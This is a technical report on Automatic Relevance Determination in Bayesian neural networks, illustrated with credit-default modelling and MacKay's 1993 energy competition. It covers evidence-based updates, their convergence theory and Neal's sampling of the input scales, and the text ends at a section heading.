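# Automatic Relevance Determination in Bayesian Neural Networks and the Black-Box Objection

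## Bayesian neural networks and the charge that they are black boxes

Automatic Relevance Determination (ARD) is a statistical method for estimating which of a model's inputs matter to its predictions. The physicist David MacKay and the computer scientist Radford Neal developed it in the early 1990s for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The method gives each input a number that controls how large its weights are likely to be, learns these numbers from the data, and ranks the inputs by them. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) traces the method from neural networks to Gaussian processes (models that put a probability distribution directly on functions), where it is now the standard way to select inputs. Some researchers also offer the ranking as an answer to the old complaint that nobody can follow how neural networks arrive at their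 outputs.

The complaint matters in lending, for example. Suppose a bank wants to predict which of its credit card customers will default, and has records like those in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), a public dataset of 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan. The dataset records whether each person defaulted, along with 23 attributes. Five are the amount of credit, gender, education, marital status and age. The other eighteen are how late the person's repayment was, the size of the bill and the amount paid for each month from April to September 2005. The bank trains a neural network on these records and uses it to compute each new applicant's probability of default. An applicant whom the bank turns down may well ask which attributes drove the result, and so may the manager who has to approve the model.

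### From 23 attributes to one probability

Mbuvha, Boulkaibet and Marwala (2019), in *Automatic Relevance Determination Bayesian Neural Networks for Credit Card Default Modelling*, trained networks on exactly these records. Their networks have one hidden layer, a row of intermediate units between the inputs and the output, with five units in it. Write $x_i$ for the value of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ for the weight from hidden unit $j$ to the output. The network computes

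$$h_j = \Psi\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{23} w_{ij}\,x_i\Big), \qquad o = c + \sum_{j=1}^{5} v_j\,h_j .$$

Each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum of all 23 attributes, adds a constant $b_j$ (a bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve $\Psi$. $\Psi$ is often the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The output $o$ is a weighted sum of the five hidden units' results plus another bias $c$. A logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-o})$, then turns $o$ into a probability of default.

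That makes 115 weights from inputs to hidden units, 5 weights to the output and 6 biases, or 126 numbers in total. The network is tiny by current standards, and the bank can see all of it. Anyone with the file could recompute an applicant's score on a pocket calculator. The term "black box" can therefore mislead. As *Using Neural Networks with Routine Health Records to Identify Suicide Risk* explains, it refers to a model too complex for anyone to restate as a set of simple, meaningful rules, even though the model's equation is available.

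Take away the hidden layer and the difficulty largely goes away. A network that connects the inputs directly to one logistic output is the same thing as logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Each attribute then has exactly one weight, and raising $x_i$ by one unit shifts $o$ by that weight for every applicant alike. With a hidden layer, the effect of a small change in input $i$ is

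$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} v_j\,\Psi'(a_j)\,w_{ij},$$

where $a_j$ is the total inside $\Psi$ for unit $j$. The slope $\Psi'(a_j)$ depends on all the applicant's other attributes. For tanh it equals 1 when $a_j = 0$ and about 0.01 when $a_j = 3$. So the same extra month of late payment, through the same weight, can count a hundred times more for one applicant than for another. Large weights can also cancel. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights and biases, and their output weights are +2 and −2, the pair contributes nothing to any applicant's score, however large the incoming weights are.

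A network's behaviour also does not fix its weights. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) counts the ways of changing the weights without changing any output. One can swap two hidden units along with all their weights. With tanh, one can also reverse the signs of the weights and bias going into a unit and of the weight coming out of it, since tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). Five hidden units allow 5! orderings and 2⁵ sign patterns, which makes 3,840 versions of the same function, and 128 units allow about 1.3 × 10²⁵⁴. Suppose the bank's analyst finds a weight of −0.8 from age to hidden unit 3. In an equally good copy of the network, that weight is +0.8 and leads to unit 5, so the analyst has learned almost nothing about how age affects default. Wiese and colleagues suggest removing the duplicates afterwards, and they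 think that what remains is easier to interpret. That may be true, but the slopes would still vary from one applicant to the next.

### Treating the weights as uncertain

Ordinary training searches for one set of weights that fits the records well. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, set out an alternative in which one infers how probable different sets of weights are. Let $\mathbf{w}$ stand for all the weights and biases together and $D$ for the data. Bayes' rule gives

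$$P(\mathbf{w}\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid \mathbf{w})\,P(\mathbf{w})}{P(D)} .$$

The prior $P(\mathbf{w})$ is a distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before looking at the data. The likelihood $P(D\mid\mathbf{w})$ is the probability of the observed outcomes if $\mathbf{w}$ were the right weights. The posterior $P(\mathbf{w}\mid D)$ combines the two. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, calls the denominator in Bayes' rule the evidence. Here it only makes the posterior add up to one, but it becomes important for learning the prior itself from data.

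For card default, the likelihood is the product of one factor per training record: $p$, the network's probability of default for that person, if the cardholder defaulted, and $1-p$ if not. A network that gives 0.9 to someone who went on to default therefore has a higher likelihood on that record than one that gives 0.1. *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (2025) notes that the negative logarithm of the product is the cross-entropy loss that engineers already minimise when they train classifiers. The Bayesian treatment therefore keeps the usual measure of fit but uses it differently.

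To predict the outcome $y^*$ for a new applicant with attributes $x^*$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$P(y^*\mid x^*, D) = \int P(y^*\mid x^*, \mathbf{w})\,P(\mathbf{w}\mid D)\,d\mathbf{w} .$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for any network of practical interest. Instead, one draws sets of weights from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and averages the network's outputs across them. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), for instance, uses 100 sets.

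The sampled networks behind the average also show how uncertain a prediction is, which a single network does not. Two applicants might both have an average default probability of 25%. For one, every sampled network gives a figure close to 25%, while for the other, half the networks give 5% and half give 45%. A bank might reasonably approve or refuse the first applicant on the average alone and send the second to a loan officer. Mbuvha and colleagues count the lack of such information as one of two shortcomings of ordinary networks in credit work. The other is that ordinary networks don't indicate which attributes are relevant. Averaging does not help with that, because the bank now has a hundred sets of 126 numbers to interpret instead of one.

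### Weight decay is a prior with one scale

The prior may look like an exotic addition, but most people who train neural networks use one without calling it that. A network that only minimises its error on the training records tends to overfit, meaning that it picks up accidents of those records that will not recur. The common remedy is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Write $E_D$ for the error on the data. Training with weight decay then minimises

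$$M(\mathbf{w}) = E_D(\mathbf{w}) + \alpha E_W(\mathbf{w}), \qquad E_W = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k^2 ,$$

where the sum runs over all the weights and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. (For regression there is a second constant, β, in front of $E_D$, which represents the noise level.)

In the negative logarithm of the posterior, the likelihood becomes $E_D$. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the priors contribute $\sum_k w_k^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. With $\alpha = 1/\sigma^2$, the total is $M(\mathbf{w})$ plus a constant. Minimising the penalised error therefore finds the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior, which is how MacKay interprets it in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*. Work on much larger networks, such as *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural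 Networks* (2025), relies on the same identity.

For example, a prior scale of σ = 0.5 corresponds to α = 4, so a weight of 1 adds 2 to $M$ and a weight of 2 adds 8. Increasing a weight from 1 to 2 therefore lowers $M$ only if it improves the fit to the data by more than 6 units of log-likelihood.

In plain weight decay the scale σ is the same for every weight. Before seeing any records, the bank in effect assumes that marital status and last month's repayment record will have weights of about the same size. MacKay objected that any finite dataset contains chance correlations between useless inputs and the outcome, so a network with one shared decay constant α will give those "junk" inputs nonzero weights. Raising α to suppress them also shrinks the weights of the useful inputs, and lowering it lets the junk inputs' weights grow to fit noise. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*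 MacKay had already found that the evidence was a much worse guide to a network's error on new data when all weights shared one decay rate.

ARD replaces the shared scale with a separate one for each input. All five weights leaving input $i$ have the same Gaussian prior, with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and precision $\alpha_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$, and the data determine the scales, through either maximising the evidence or sampling. The bank's network has 23 scales for the attributes, and MacKay's version adds one for the hidden biases and one for the weights to the output. If an attribute doesn't help prediction, its $\sigma_i$ should be small, keeping all five of its weights near zero. MacKay used ARD to win a 1993 contest to predict a building's energy use by a clear margin, and Cai estimates that there were roughly 150 entrants.

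Grouping the weights by input also avoids part of the difficulty of interpreting them. With tanh units and a prior centred on zero, each set of weights has a counterpart of equal posterior probability in which one hidden unit's signs are reversed. The posterior mean of any single $w_{ij}$ is therefore exactly zero, whatever the data. Reversing signs or swapping units does not change the sum of squares $\sum_j w_{ij}^2$, and $\sigma_i$ describes how large that sum is likely to be. All 3,840 equivalent versions of the network therefore share the same scale for each input. It is less clear whether that scale measures what a refused applicant wants to know, because large weights can cancel.

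### The objection and the proposed answer

The black-box objection is that neural networks should not make or guide high-stakes decisions, because people cannot follow how the networks reach their outputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a leading statement of the objection, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps proprietary. Rudin wants decision makers to use models that are interpretable from the start. ARD could help only with complexity. A bank could deal with secrecy by publishing all 126 numbers, but the rest of the objection would still apply.

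*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper on financial regulation from the Bank for International Settlements, lists deep learning among the models that are often difficult to explain, and treats explainability as essential to accountability and consumer trust. Lenders are using such models anyway. The Latin American digital bank Nubank describes its risk model, nuFormer, as a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Nubank's *CTO details AI transformation strategy built on data* (2026) reports that nuFormer is live in the bank's largest credit segment in Brazil. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 63% would be willing to use a black-box model if it performed better than an explainable one. The technology vendors SAS and Microsoft were behind the survey, so the figure deserves some caution.

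Mbuvha and colleagues think ARD can meet part of the objection without giving up the network. They claim that it lets decision makers infer the relative influence of different attributes on the network's output, which helps to answer the charge that neural networks are black boxes without any interpretation. In places they go further, writing that the ranking of attributes allows lenders to understand the drivers of credit risk, explain the model's output to consumers, and give clients the "right to explanation" associated with European data protection law. MacKay was more reserved about the fitted constants in the energy contest, saying that they give "at least a qualitative indication" of an input's relevance.

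The word "influence" means something different in each of these claims. If education ranks near the top of the bank's list, that might mean that the network would predict noticeably worse without it (its predictive importance), or that an applicant's score would change a good deal if the bank changed the education entry and left the other 22 alone (the model's sensitivity to it). A claim about the drivers of credit risk seems to require more than either, namely that more schooling would itself make a person more likely to repay. That causal effect might be absent even where the network relies heavily on the attribute. Which of these, if any, does a large $\sigma_i$ support? Even if it supports one of them, the bank still has a single ranking for all 30,000 cardholders, while the applicant it turned down wants to know about one decision, so the ranking may not be enough to answer the objection.

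## How a separate prior scale for each input is fitted to data

ARD infers the bank's 23 scales from the data, so the meaning of a large $\sigma_i$ depends on the criterion used to infer them. MacKay's procedure alternates between fitting the weights and resetting the scales, and most of it is ordinary training.

### The prior and the evidence

Call each group of weights that shares a scale a class, so that the bank's network has 25 classes, two of them for the hidden biases and the output weights. With $k_c$ weights in class $c$ and precision $\alpha_c$, the prior that MacKay uses is

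$$P(\mathbf{w}\mid \boldsymbol{\alpha}) = \prod_c \Big(\frac{\alpha_c}{2\pi}\Big)^{k_c/2} \exp\Big(-\frac{\alpha_c}{2}\sum_{k\in c} w_k^2\Big).$$

The exponential is the familiar weight-decay penalty. The factor in front of it makes a wide Gaussian low everywhere. For a class of five weights, making $\sigma_c$ ten times larger divides that factor by 100,000.

The scales cannot be found by the same minimisation that finds the weights. Minimising the penalised error $M$ over $\alpha_c$ as well always gives $\alpha_c = 0$, because that removes the penalty. Maximising the joint probability of weights and scales, with the factor in front included, also fails. If all five of an attribute's weights are set to zero, the joint probability grows without limit as $\alpha_c$ rises, even if the attribute is the most useful one in the data.

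MacKay's way out is to average over the weights before comparing scales. The quantity to maximise is the evidence,

$$P(D\mid\boldsymbol{\alpha}) = \int P(D\mid\mathbf{w})\,P(\mathbf{w}\mid\boldsymbol{\alpha})\,d\mathbf{w},$$

which is the denominator of Bayes' rule with the scales written out. It is the average likelihood of all the networks that the prior allows, each weighted by its prior probability.

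Averaging penalises flexibility that the data do not support. Cai explains that this happens because the evidence is a probability distribution over possible datasets, so it must add up to one. Suppose the bank puts a wide prior on the weights from marital status. The prior then covers networks in which marriage sharply raises the risk of default, networks in which it sharply lowers it, and many in between, so it spreads its probability over all the datasets these networks would produce. If marital status makes no difference in the actual records, a narrow prior will have put more probability on records like them.

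The same effect appears in the integral. Suppose only weights within 0.1 of zero fit the records well. A prior with σ = 0.1 has 68% of its probability in that range and one with σ = 1 has only 8%, so the average likelihood is much lower under the wide prior, even though both priors allow the best-fitting network. If a weight near 1 fits the records best instead, the average likelihood is lower under the narrow prior, because it has almost no probability there.

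The usual alternative is to hold back some records and use them to compare different penalties. That works for one constant, but with a separate constant for each of 23 attributes and only three candidate values per constant, there are about 94 billion combinations. The evidence has a gradient with respect to every $\alpha_c$, so one can adjust all of them at once, and in principle every record can be used for training.

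### The updating procedure

MacKay approximates the integral around the best weights. One round goes as follows.

1. Starting from some guess for the $\alpha_c$, find the weights $\mathbf{w}^*$ that minimise $M(\mathbf{w}) = E_D + \sum_c \frac{\alpha_c}{2}\sum_{k\in c} w_k^2$. This is ordinary training with a separate decay constant for each class.
2. Compute $A$, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $\mathbf{w}^*$, and treat the posterior as a Gaussian with mean $\mathbf{w}^*$ and covariance $A^{-1}$. For the bank, $A$ has 126 rows and 126 columns. Each diagonal entry of $A^{-1}$ is the squared error bar on one weight.
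3. For each input $i$, compute $\gamma_i = k_i - \alpha_i\,\mathrm{Tr}_i(A^{-1})$, where $k_i$ is the number of weights leaving the input and $\mathrm{Tr}_i$ adds up their diagonal entries.
4. Set $\alpha_i = \gamma_i \big/ \sum_j w_{ij}^2$.
5. Return to the first step with the new values, and stop when they no longer change.

The hidden biases and output weights get the same treatment. Steps 3 and 4 follow from the Gaussian approximation, under which the integral has a closed form:

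$$\log P(D\mid\boldsymbol{\alpha}) \approx -M(\mathbf{w}^*) + \sum_c \frac{k_c}{2}\log\alpha_c - \frac{1}{2}\log\det A + \text{constant}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha_i$ to zero gives $k_i/\alpha_i - \sum_j w_{ij}^2 - \mathrm{Tr}_i(A^{-1}) = 0$, and multiplying by $\alpha_i$ gives step 4. The derivation assumes the curvature of the data error $E_D$ stays the same when $\alpha_i$ changes. This holds exactly for a linear model with Gaussian noise but only approximately for a network.

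MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, calls γ the number of well-determined parameters. If the data determine a weight independently of the others, and $\lambda$ is the curvature of $E_D$ along it, then its entry in $A$ is $\lambda+\alpha_i$, so it contributes $1-\alpha_i/(\lambda+\alpha_i) = \lambda/(\lambda+\alpha_i)$ to $\gamma_i$. The contribution is near 1 when the data constrain the weight much more tightly than the prior does, and near 0 when the reverse is true. Step 4, written as $\sigma_i^2 = \sum_j w_{ij}^2/\gamma_i$, therefore estimates the variance of the input's weights by dividing their sum of squares by the number of them that are well determined.

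Here is one round with invented numbers. Two standardised attributes each have five weights, and both start at α = 1. If the data determine all ten weights independently and equally well, with λ = 19 for each, then every diagonal entry of $A^{-1}$ is 1/20 = 0.05.

| | Useful attribute | Useless attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after training | 1.2, −0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 | 0.2, −0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 |
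| Sum of squares | 3.23 | 0.22 |
| $\mathrm{Tr}_i(A^{-1})$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $\gamma_i$ | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| New $\alpha_i$ | 1.47 | 21.6 |
| New $\sigma_i$ | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Both attributes have the same $\gamma_i$ because the data determine the useless attribute's weights, which are close to zero, as well as they determine the useful one's. The scales differ only because the sums of squared weights differ.

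In the next round, the larger penalty halves the useless attribute's weights, its $\gamma_i$ drops to 2.3, and its $\alpha_i$ rises to 44. After ten rounds, $\alpha_i$ is about 300 and $\sigma_i$ is 0.06, and $\sigma_i$ would keep falling towards zero for as long as the bank ran the program. The useful attribute settles almost immediately at α = 1.51 and σ = 0.81. The update never brings a scale to exactly zero in a finite number of rounds, so someone has to decide when a scale is small enough to ignore.

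For a model with a single decay constant, MacKay derives an error bar of roughly $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$ on $\log\alpha$, and considers a γ of about 3 often sufficient for good predictions. If the same formula holds roughly for each input's own constant, the useful attribute's σ of 0.81, with γ = 4.6, is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 either way. A second attribute with σ = 0.65 would be hard to tell apart from it. In a logistic regression each attribute has only one weight, so its γ cannot exceed 1. Maximisation gives no measure of this uncertainty, which is one reason Neal preferred to sample the scales along with the weights.

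MacKay had a different reason for optimism. In the energy paper, he warns that maximizing over many constants at once can give a result that doesn't represent the whole distribution, but he accepts this risk because he expected the relevances of the inputs to be roughly independent. A bank has less reason to expect independence when its attributes include six consecutive monthly bills.

### One weight, solved exactly

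For a single linear weight one can do the integral with no approximation, and the result makes it clear what the evidence rewards. Suppose the data give an estimate $\hat w$ with standard error $s$. If the true weight comes from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate varies around zero with variance $\sigma^2+s^2$, so the log evidence is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(\sigma^2+s^2) - \frac{\hat w^2}{2(\sigma^2+s^2)} + \text{constant}.$$

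The first term falls as the prior widens and the second rises. Their sum is greatest when $\sigma^2+s^2 = \hat w^2$, if that is possible. A variance cannot be negative, so

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \max(0,\ \hat w^2 - s^2).$$

The weight is kept only if its estimate is more than one standard error from zero. Here is the evidence for two estimates, both with s = 0.1, as a share of its maximum for that estimate.

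| Prior scale σ | $\hat w$ = 0.5 | $\hat w$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A prior that is too narrow does severe harm to the larger estimate, while one that is too wide does much less. For the smaller estimate, any widening of the prior is harmful.

Möderl, Leitinger and Fleury (2025) explain the threshold of one standard error geometrically in *General Pruning Criteria for Fast SBL*. Plotted against the weight, the likelihood is a bell curve with its peak at $\hat w$. The curve bends downwards within one standard error of the peak and upwards further out. Spreading a prior concentrated at zero slightly to both sides raises the average likelihood if the curve bends upwards at zero, because the likelihood gained on the side towards the peak is greater than the likelihood lost on the other side.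 It lowers the average if zero lies within one standard error of the peak. Möderl and colleagues prove that an upward bend at zero is enough for a weight to survive under a much wider class of priors and noise than the Gaussian.

Requiring an estimate to exceed one standard error is a lenient test. If an input is pure noise, $\hat w/s$ follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside the range from −1 to 1, and the input passes, about 32% of the time. Yee and Atchadé (2015), in *On the Sparse Bayesian Learning of Linear Models*, prove that for uncorrelated inputs and a known noise level the method sets a useless weight to zero with probability 0.68 whatever the sample size, because the estimate and its standard error shrink together. If ten of the bank's attributes were pure noise, a linear version of ARD would on average keep about three of them. For a group of five weights with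 a common scale, the test compares the average squared estimate with $s^2$, and by the same argument a useless group passes about 42% of the time. The useless attribute in the earlier example failed this test narrowly, with 0.049 against 0.053.

This matters less for a ranking when the dataset is large, because a noise input that ARD keeps gets a variance of $s^2(Z^2-1)$, where $Z = \hat w/s$, and $s$ is then small. With $Z = 2$ and $s = 0.01$, the input's scale would be 0.017, far below that of any attribute that matters. Yee and Atchadé therefore propose keeping an input only if $\hat\sigma^2$ exceeds $s^2$ times a multiple of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For 23 inputs and the smallest multiple their theorem allows, the estimate would have to be about 2.7 standard errors from zero. So the bank should not conclude that an attribute matters just because ARD kept it, particularly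 if the bank has few records.

The group version of the formula also reproduces an example in MacKay's *Hyperparameters*. Each of four widgets has an unknown property, measured with a noise variance of 1 as 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The average square is 9.04, so $\hat\sigma^2$ is 8.04 and α is 0.124. MacKay uses the example to compare the evidence procedure with the reverse procedure, which averages over the scale first and then finds the most probable weights. With four widgets, both estimate the first widget at 2.8. MacKay then adds four unmeasured widgets. These contribute nothing to γ, so the evidence procedure's answers don't change. Under the reverse procedure, α rises from 0.145 to 79.2 and the first estimate falls to 0.04. A network has many poorly determined weights, much like the unmeasured widgets, which is a strong reason to average over the weights and maximise over the scales.

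### The 1993 energy competition

The contest MacKay won with ARD was a hard test of the full procedure but a less clean test of the scales themselves. The American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers ran it from December 1992 to April 1993. Entrants received hourly temperature, humidity, solar flux and wind data for a building from September to December 1989, along with its use of electricity, cooling water and heating water. Each of these three targets, called A1, A2 and A3, had 2,926 data points. Entrants had to predict the targets for the next 54 days from the weather alone.

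Nobody knew how much of the past weather would matter, so MacKay included averages over several periods and used ARD to determine which inputs were relevant. The networks received 25 inputs. The weather inputs were the current values of all four weather variables, moving averages of each over 2.5, 24 and 72 hours, and a 144-hour average of temperature. The time inputs were the cosine of the position in the year, a holiday indicator, and sines and cosines for the week, the day and the half-day. Each network had a single layer of 4 to 8 tanh hidden units, and the program optimised 28 control constants at once: one for each input, one for the hidden biases, one for the output weights and, presumably, one for the noise.

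MacKay trained about twenty networks for each target, varying the starting point and the number of hidden units. Each network took about a day to train on a workstation of the time. He then averaged the outputs of the best networks, called a committee, to make the prediction. The committee for cooling water had nine networks, and every committee did better on held-back data than any single network.

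For heating water, the constants indicated that the time of year and the current temperature were the most relevant inputs. The holiday indicator, the time of day, the current sun and wind, the 144-hour average temperature and the 72-hour average humidity were also highly relevant, but current humidity was not. Solar flux mattered over 24 hours, and none of the 2.5-hour averages seemed to matter much. Most of this is plausible for a large building that warms and cools slowly, but nobody had an independent list of the relevant inputs to check it against. The top ranking of the time of year is also hard to interpret, because the cosine of the year angle only rises from September to December and could stand in for anything else that drifted over those months.

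In the second part of the competition, the task was to use four fixed sensors to predict the reading of a solar sensor that turned to follow the sun. Past readings and the day of the week should have no bearing on this, but MacKay did not realise that at first and included them as inputs. ARD marked all of them as irrelevant, and he removed them "without physical comprehension of the problem". This is probably the best evidence in the paper that a small scale identifies a useless input.

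MacKay also measured how much ARD had helped by training the final networks further with three decay constants in place of the 28. Their error on the held-back data rose by 5% to 30% as the weights of the less relevant inputs began to fit noise. Networks that continued training with ARD did not overfit.

The advantage was much smaller on the competition's own test data. The scores below are root mean square errors as a percentage of the target's average, so lower is better.

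| Target | ARD | ARD off | Runner-up | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
| A2, cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| A3, heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |

For heating water, switching ARD off reduced the error from 0.532 to 0.495 in the original units. Averaged over the three targets, the scores are 12.8 with ARD and 13.0 without. MacKay attributes the heating water result to other effects that dominated the test errors. The building was a university engineering centre, its students stayed away for the first weeks of January, and a whole department had moved out. That seems reasonable, but then we can learn little about the separate scales from the size of MacKay's win, because most of the margin came from heating water, where most other entries were badly biased and MacKay's networks did well with or without ARD.

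The comparison may still understate what ARD contributed, because the "ARD off" networks started from weights found with ARD and used inputs that ARD had helped to select. MacKay thought ARD's greatest contribution might have been to show that long time delays were worth including. Nobody ran the contest again with networks that had never used ARD, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

In 1992 MacKay reported that the evidence correlated well with performance on new data for models well matched to their problem. In the competition, however, the numerical evaluation of the evidence "proved problematic", and he ranked the networks by their error on held-back data instead. He trained on only a quarter of the records, partly for speed and partly to keep the rest for this ranking. The evidence was supposed to make a validation set unnecessary, but its best-known application used one. The updates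 for the scales rely on the same Gaussian approximation as the evidence. They evidently worked well enough to control overfitting, but that requires less accuracy than getting each scale right.

### What the updates optimise, and why they can stop in different places

MacKay justified the procedure largely by its results. The mathematical analysis came later and mostly covers linear models with one weight per input. For these, let $y$ be the vector of outcomes, $\phi_i$ the vector of input $i$'s values across all records, and $1/\beta$ the noise variance. Wipf and Nagarajan (2007), in *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination*, start from the exact evidence, which in this report's notation means minimising

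$$\log\det C + y^{\top}C^{-1}y, \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{\beta} I + \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}.$$

The first term penalizes flexibility and increases with each $\sigma_i^2$. The second measures how badly the model fits, and widening any prior reduces it. As functions of the variances, the penalty is concave (it curves downwards) and the fit term is convex (it curves upwards), so their sum can have several local minima.

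Wipf and Nagarajan then show that the weights ARD arrives at are exactly those that minimise

$$\lVert y-\Phi\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,g(w_1^2, w_2^2, \dots),$$

where $\Phi$ has the vectors $\phi_i$ as its columns. This is penalised fitting again, with an unusual penalty $g$. It is concave in the size of each weight, so it rises most steeply near zero and flattens out further away. Small weights therefore tend to go to zero while large ones suffer relatively little shrinkage. The penalty also does not split into a separate term for each weight, except when the inputs are uncorrelated. It depends on the noise level and on the values of all the inputs together. If the bank adds a 24th attribute, the effective penalty on the other 23 can change, even though their priors looked independent when the bank wrote them down. So a relevance score describes an input as a member of a particular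 set of inputs.

The number of low points also depends on the inputs. Wipf and Nagarajan prove that there is only one if the inputs are all uncorrelated and on a common scale. With more inputs than records, there can be many. Even then, in the limit of no noise, ARD has no more low points than any penalty that treats the weights separately and always has its lowest point at the solution with the fewest nonzero weights. The lasso, a common method that penalises the absolute sizes of the weights, has no spurious low points, but its single solution may not be the one with the fewest inputs.

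MacKay's updates can also stop at a point that is not a local minimum. If a variance reaches zero, the corresponding weight is zero in the next round, and step 4 leaves the variance at zero whether or not the input is useful. Wipf and Nagarajan point out that a single update can also make the objective worse. Their alternative starts from the lasso solution, recomputes the penalty on each weight, solves the lasso again, and repeats. They prove that this always converges to a local minimum or, rarely, to a saddle point.

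Li, Mao and colleagues prove in *On Hyper-Parameter Estimation in Empirical Bayes* that MacKay's algorithm increases the evidence at every iteration, which appears to contradict the previous result. But their proof covers a different version of step 4, which holds the weights fixed and finds the α that maximizes a lower bound on the evidence. The formula people actually use takes one step towards that α, and the guarantee does not cover it.

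A third approach is to update one scale at a time. Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, show that when all the other scales are fixed, the evidence has exactly one maximum in the remaining one. The one-weight formula gives this maximum, with $\hat w$ and $s$ calculated given the other scales. Each update raises the evidence unless the scale is already at its maximum, and an input that has dropped out can come back in. A point where every scale is at its own maximum is also a joint maximum, though not necessarily the only one. Wipf and Nagarajan suspect that updating one scale at a time makes it easier to get stuck in a poor maximum when there are more inputs than records.

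The one-at-a-time rule is still used because it requires little computation. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply it in *Efficient Network Automatic Relevance Determination* to linear models that predict several related outcomes from thousands of genes or proteins. A standard update for these models requires computation proportional to the cube of the number of inputs. Their sequential method starts with a few inputs and adds another when the evidence favours it, which avoids most of that computation if few inputs turn out to matter.

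None of these guarantees carries over to the bank's network. Its outcomes are yes or no, so the Gaussian posterior would be an approximation even without a hidden layer. With a hidden layer, the training error itself also has many local minima. The 3,840 symmetrical copies of a network have the same scales, but solutions that compute different functions may have different scales. In the energy contest, the nine networks in the cooling-water committee made visibly different predictions. If the bank trains its network twice from different starting weights, it may get two different sets of scales from the same records, and therefore two different rankings of the attributes.

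## Sampling the scales, and other priors that shrink inputs

MacKay's updates give the bank one best value for each scale, with no indication of how far off it might be. Neal instead treats the scales as unknowns, like the weights. Each scale gets its own prior, and a sampler draws weights and scales together from their joint posterior. Neal developed the method in his thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, where he tested it on synthetic and real data and found it effective in determining which inputs were relevant.

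### A prior on each scale, and the loop that samples it

The prior that Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes has three levels:

$$w_{ij}\mid\sigma_i \sim N(0,\sigma_i^2), \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\,\Big|\,\sigma_* \sim \text{Gamma}\Big(\text{mean } \frac{1}{\sigma_*^2},\ \text{shape } \frac{\nu}{2}\Big), \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma_*^2}\sim\text{Gamma}.$$

Here $\sigma_*$ is a common scale for all 23 attributes, and ν controls how tightly the individual scales cluster around it. The second level is called a hyperprior, because it is a prior on the parameter of another prior. Written for the variance, it is an inverse-gamma distribution:

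$$p(\sigma_i^2\mid\sigma_*) \propto (\sigma_i^2)^{-(\nu/2+1)}\exp\Big(-\frac{\nu\sigma_*^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big).$$

Lampinen and Vehtari (2001), in *Bayesian Approach for Neural Networks*, point out that this hyperprior is equivalent to ν earlier measurements with an average square of $\sigma_*^2$. They set ν = 0.5, so it carries as much information as half a weight.

The sampler repeats three steps.

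1. Hold the scales fixed and move all 126 weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Give each weight a random momentum, follow the resulting path through many small steps using the same gradients as ordinary training, and accept the end point with probability $\min(1, P_{\text{end}}/P_{\text{start}})$, where $P$ is the joint probability of weights and momentum. If the end point fails this test, stay at the start.
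2. Hold the weights fixed and draw a new $\sigma_i^2$ for each input.
3. Draw a new $\sigma_*$ given the 23 scales.

After discarding the early rounds, the bank keeps the rest as its sample.

The second step is easy because, once the weights are known, the data carry no further information about $\sigma_i$. Multiplying the Gaussian densities of the input's $k$ weights by the hyperprior gives another inverse-gamma distribution:

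$$p(\sigma_i^2\mid \mathbf{w},\sigma_*) \propto (\sigma_i^2)^{-((\nu+k)/2+1)}\exp\Big(-\frac{\nu\sigma_*^2+\sum_j w_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big).$$

The sampler draws a new variance for the weights from input $i$, given their current values, by dividing $\nu\sigma_*^2+\sum_j w_{ij}^2$ by a random number from a chi-squared distribution with $\nu+k$ degrees of freedom. Drawing one quantity from its distribution given all the others is called Gibbs sampling. The sampler needs no counterpart to MacKay's γ, because poorly determined weights vary more from round to round.

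Neal leaves the scales out of the HMC step because the step sizes depend on them. HMC works well only if each weight moves in steps of a suitable size, and a weight from an input with typically large values needs smaller steps. For hidden units, Neal works out the typical values from the current scales, and the method remains correct only if those scales stay fixed along the path.

### What the draws add to a single best value

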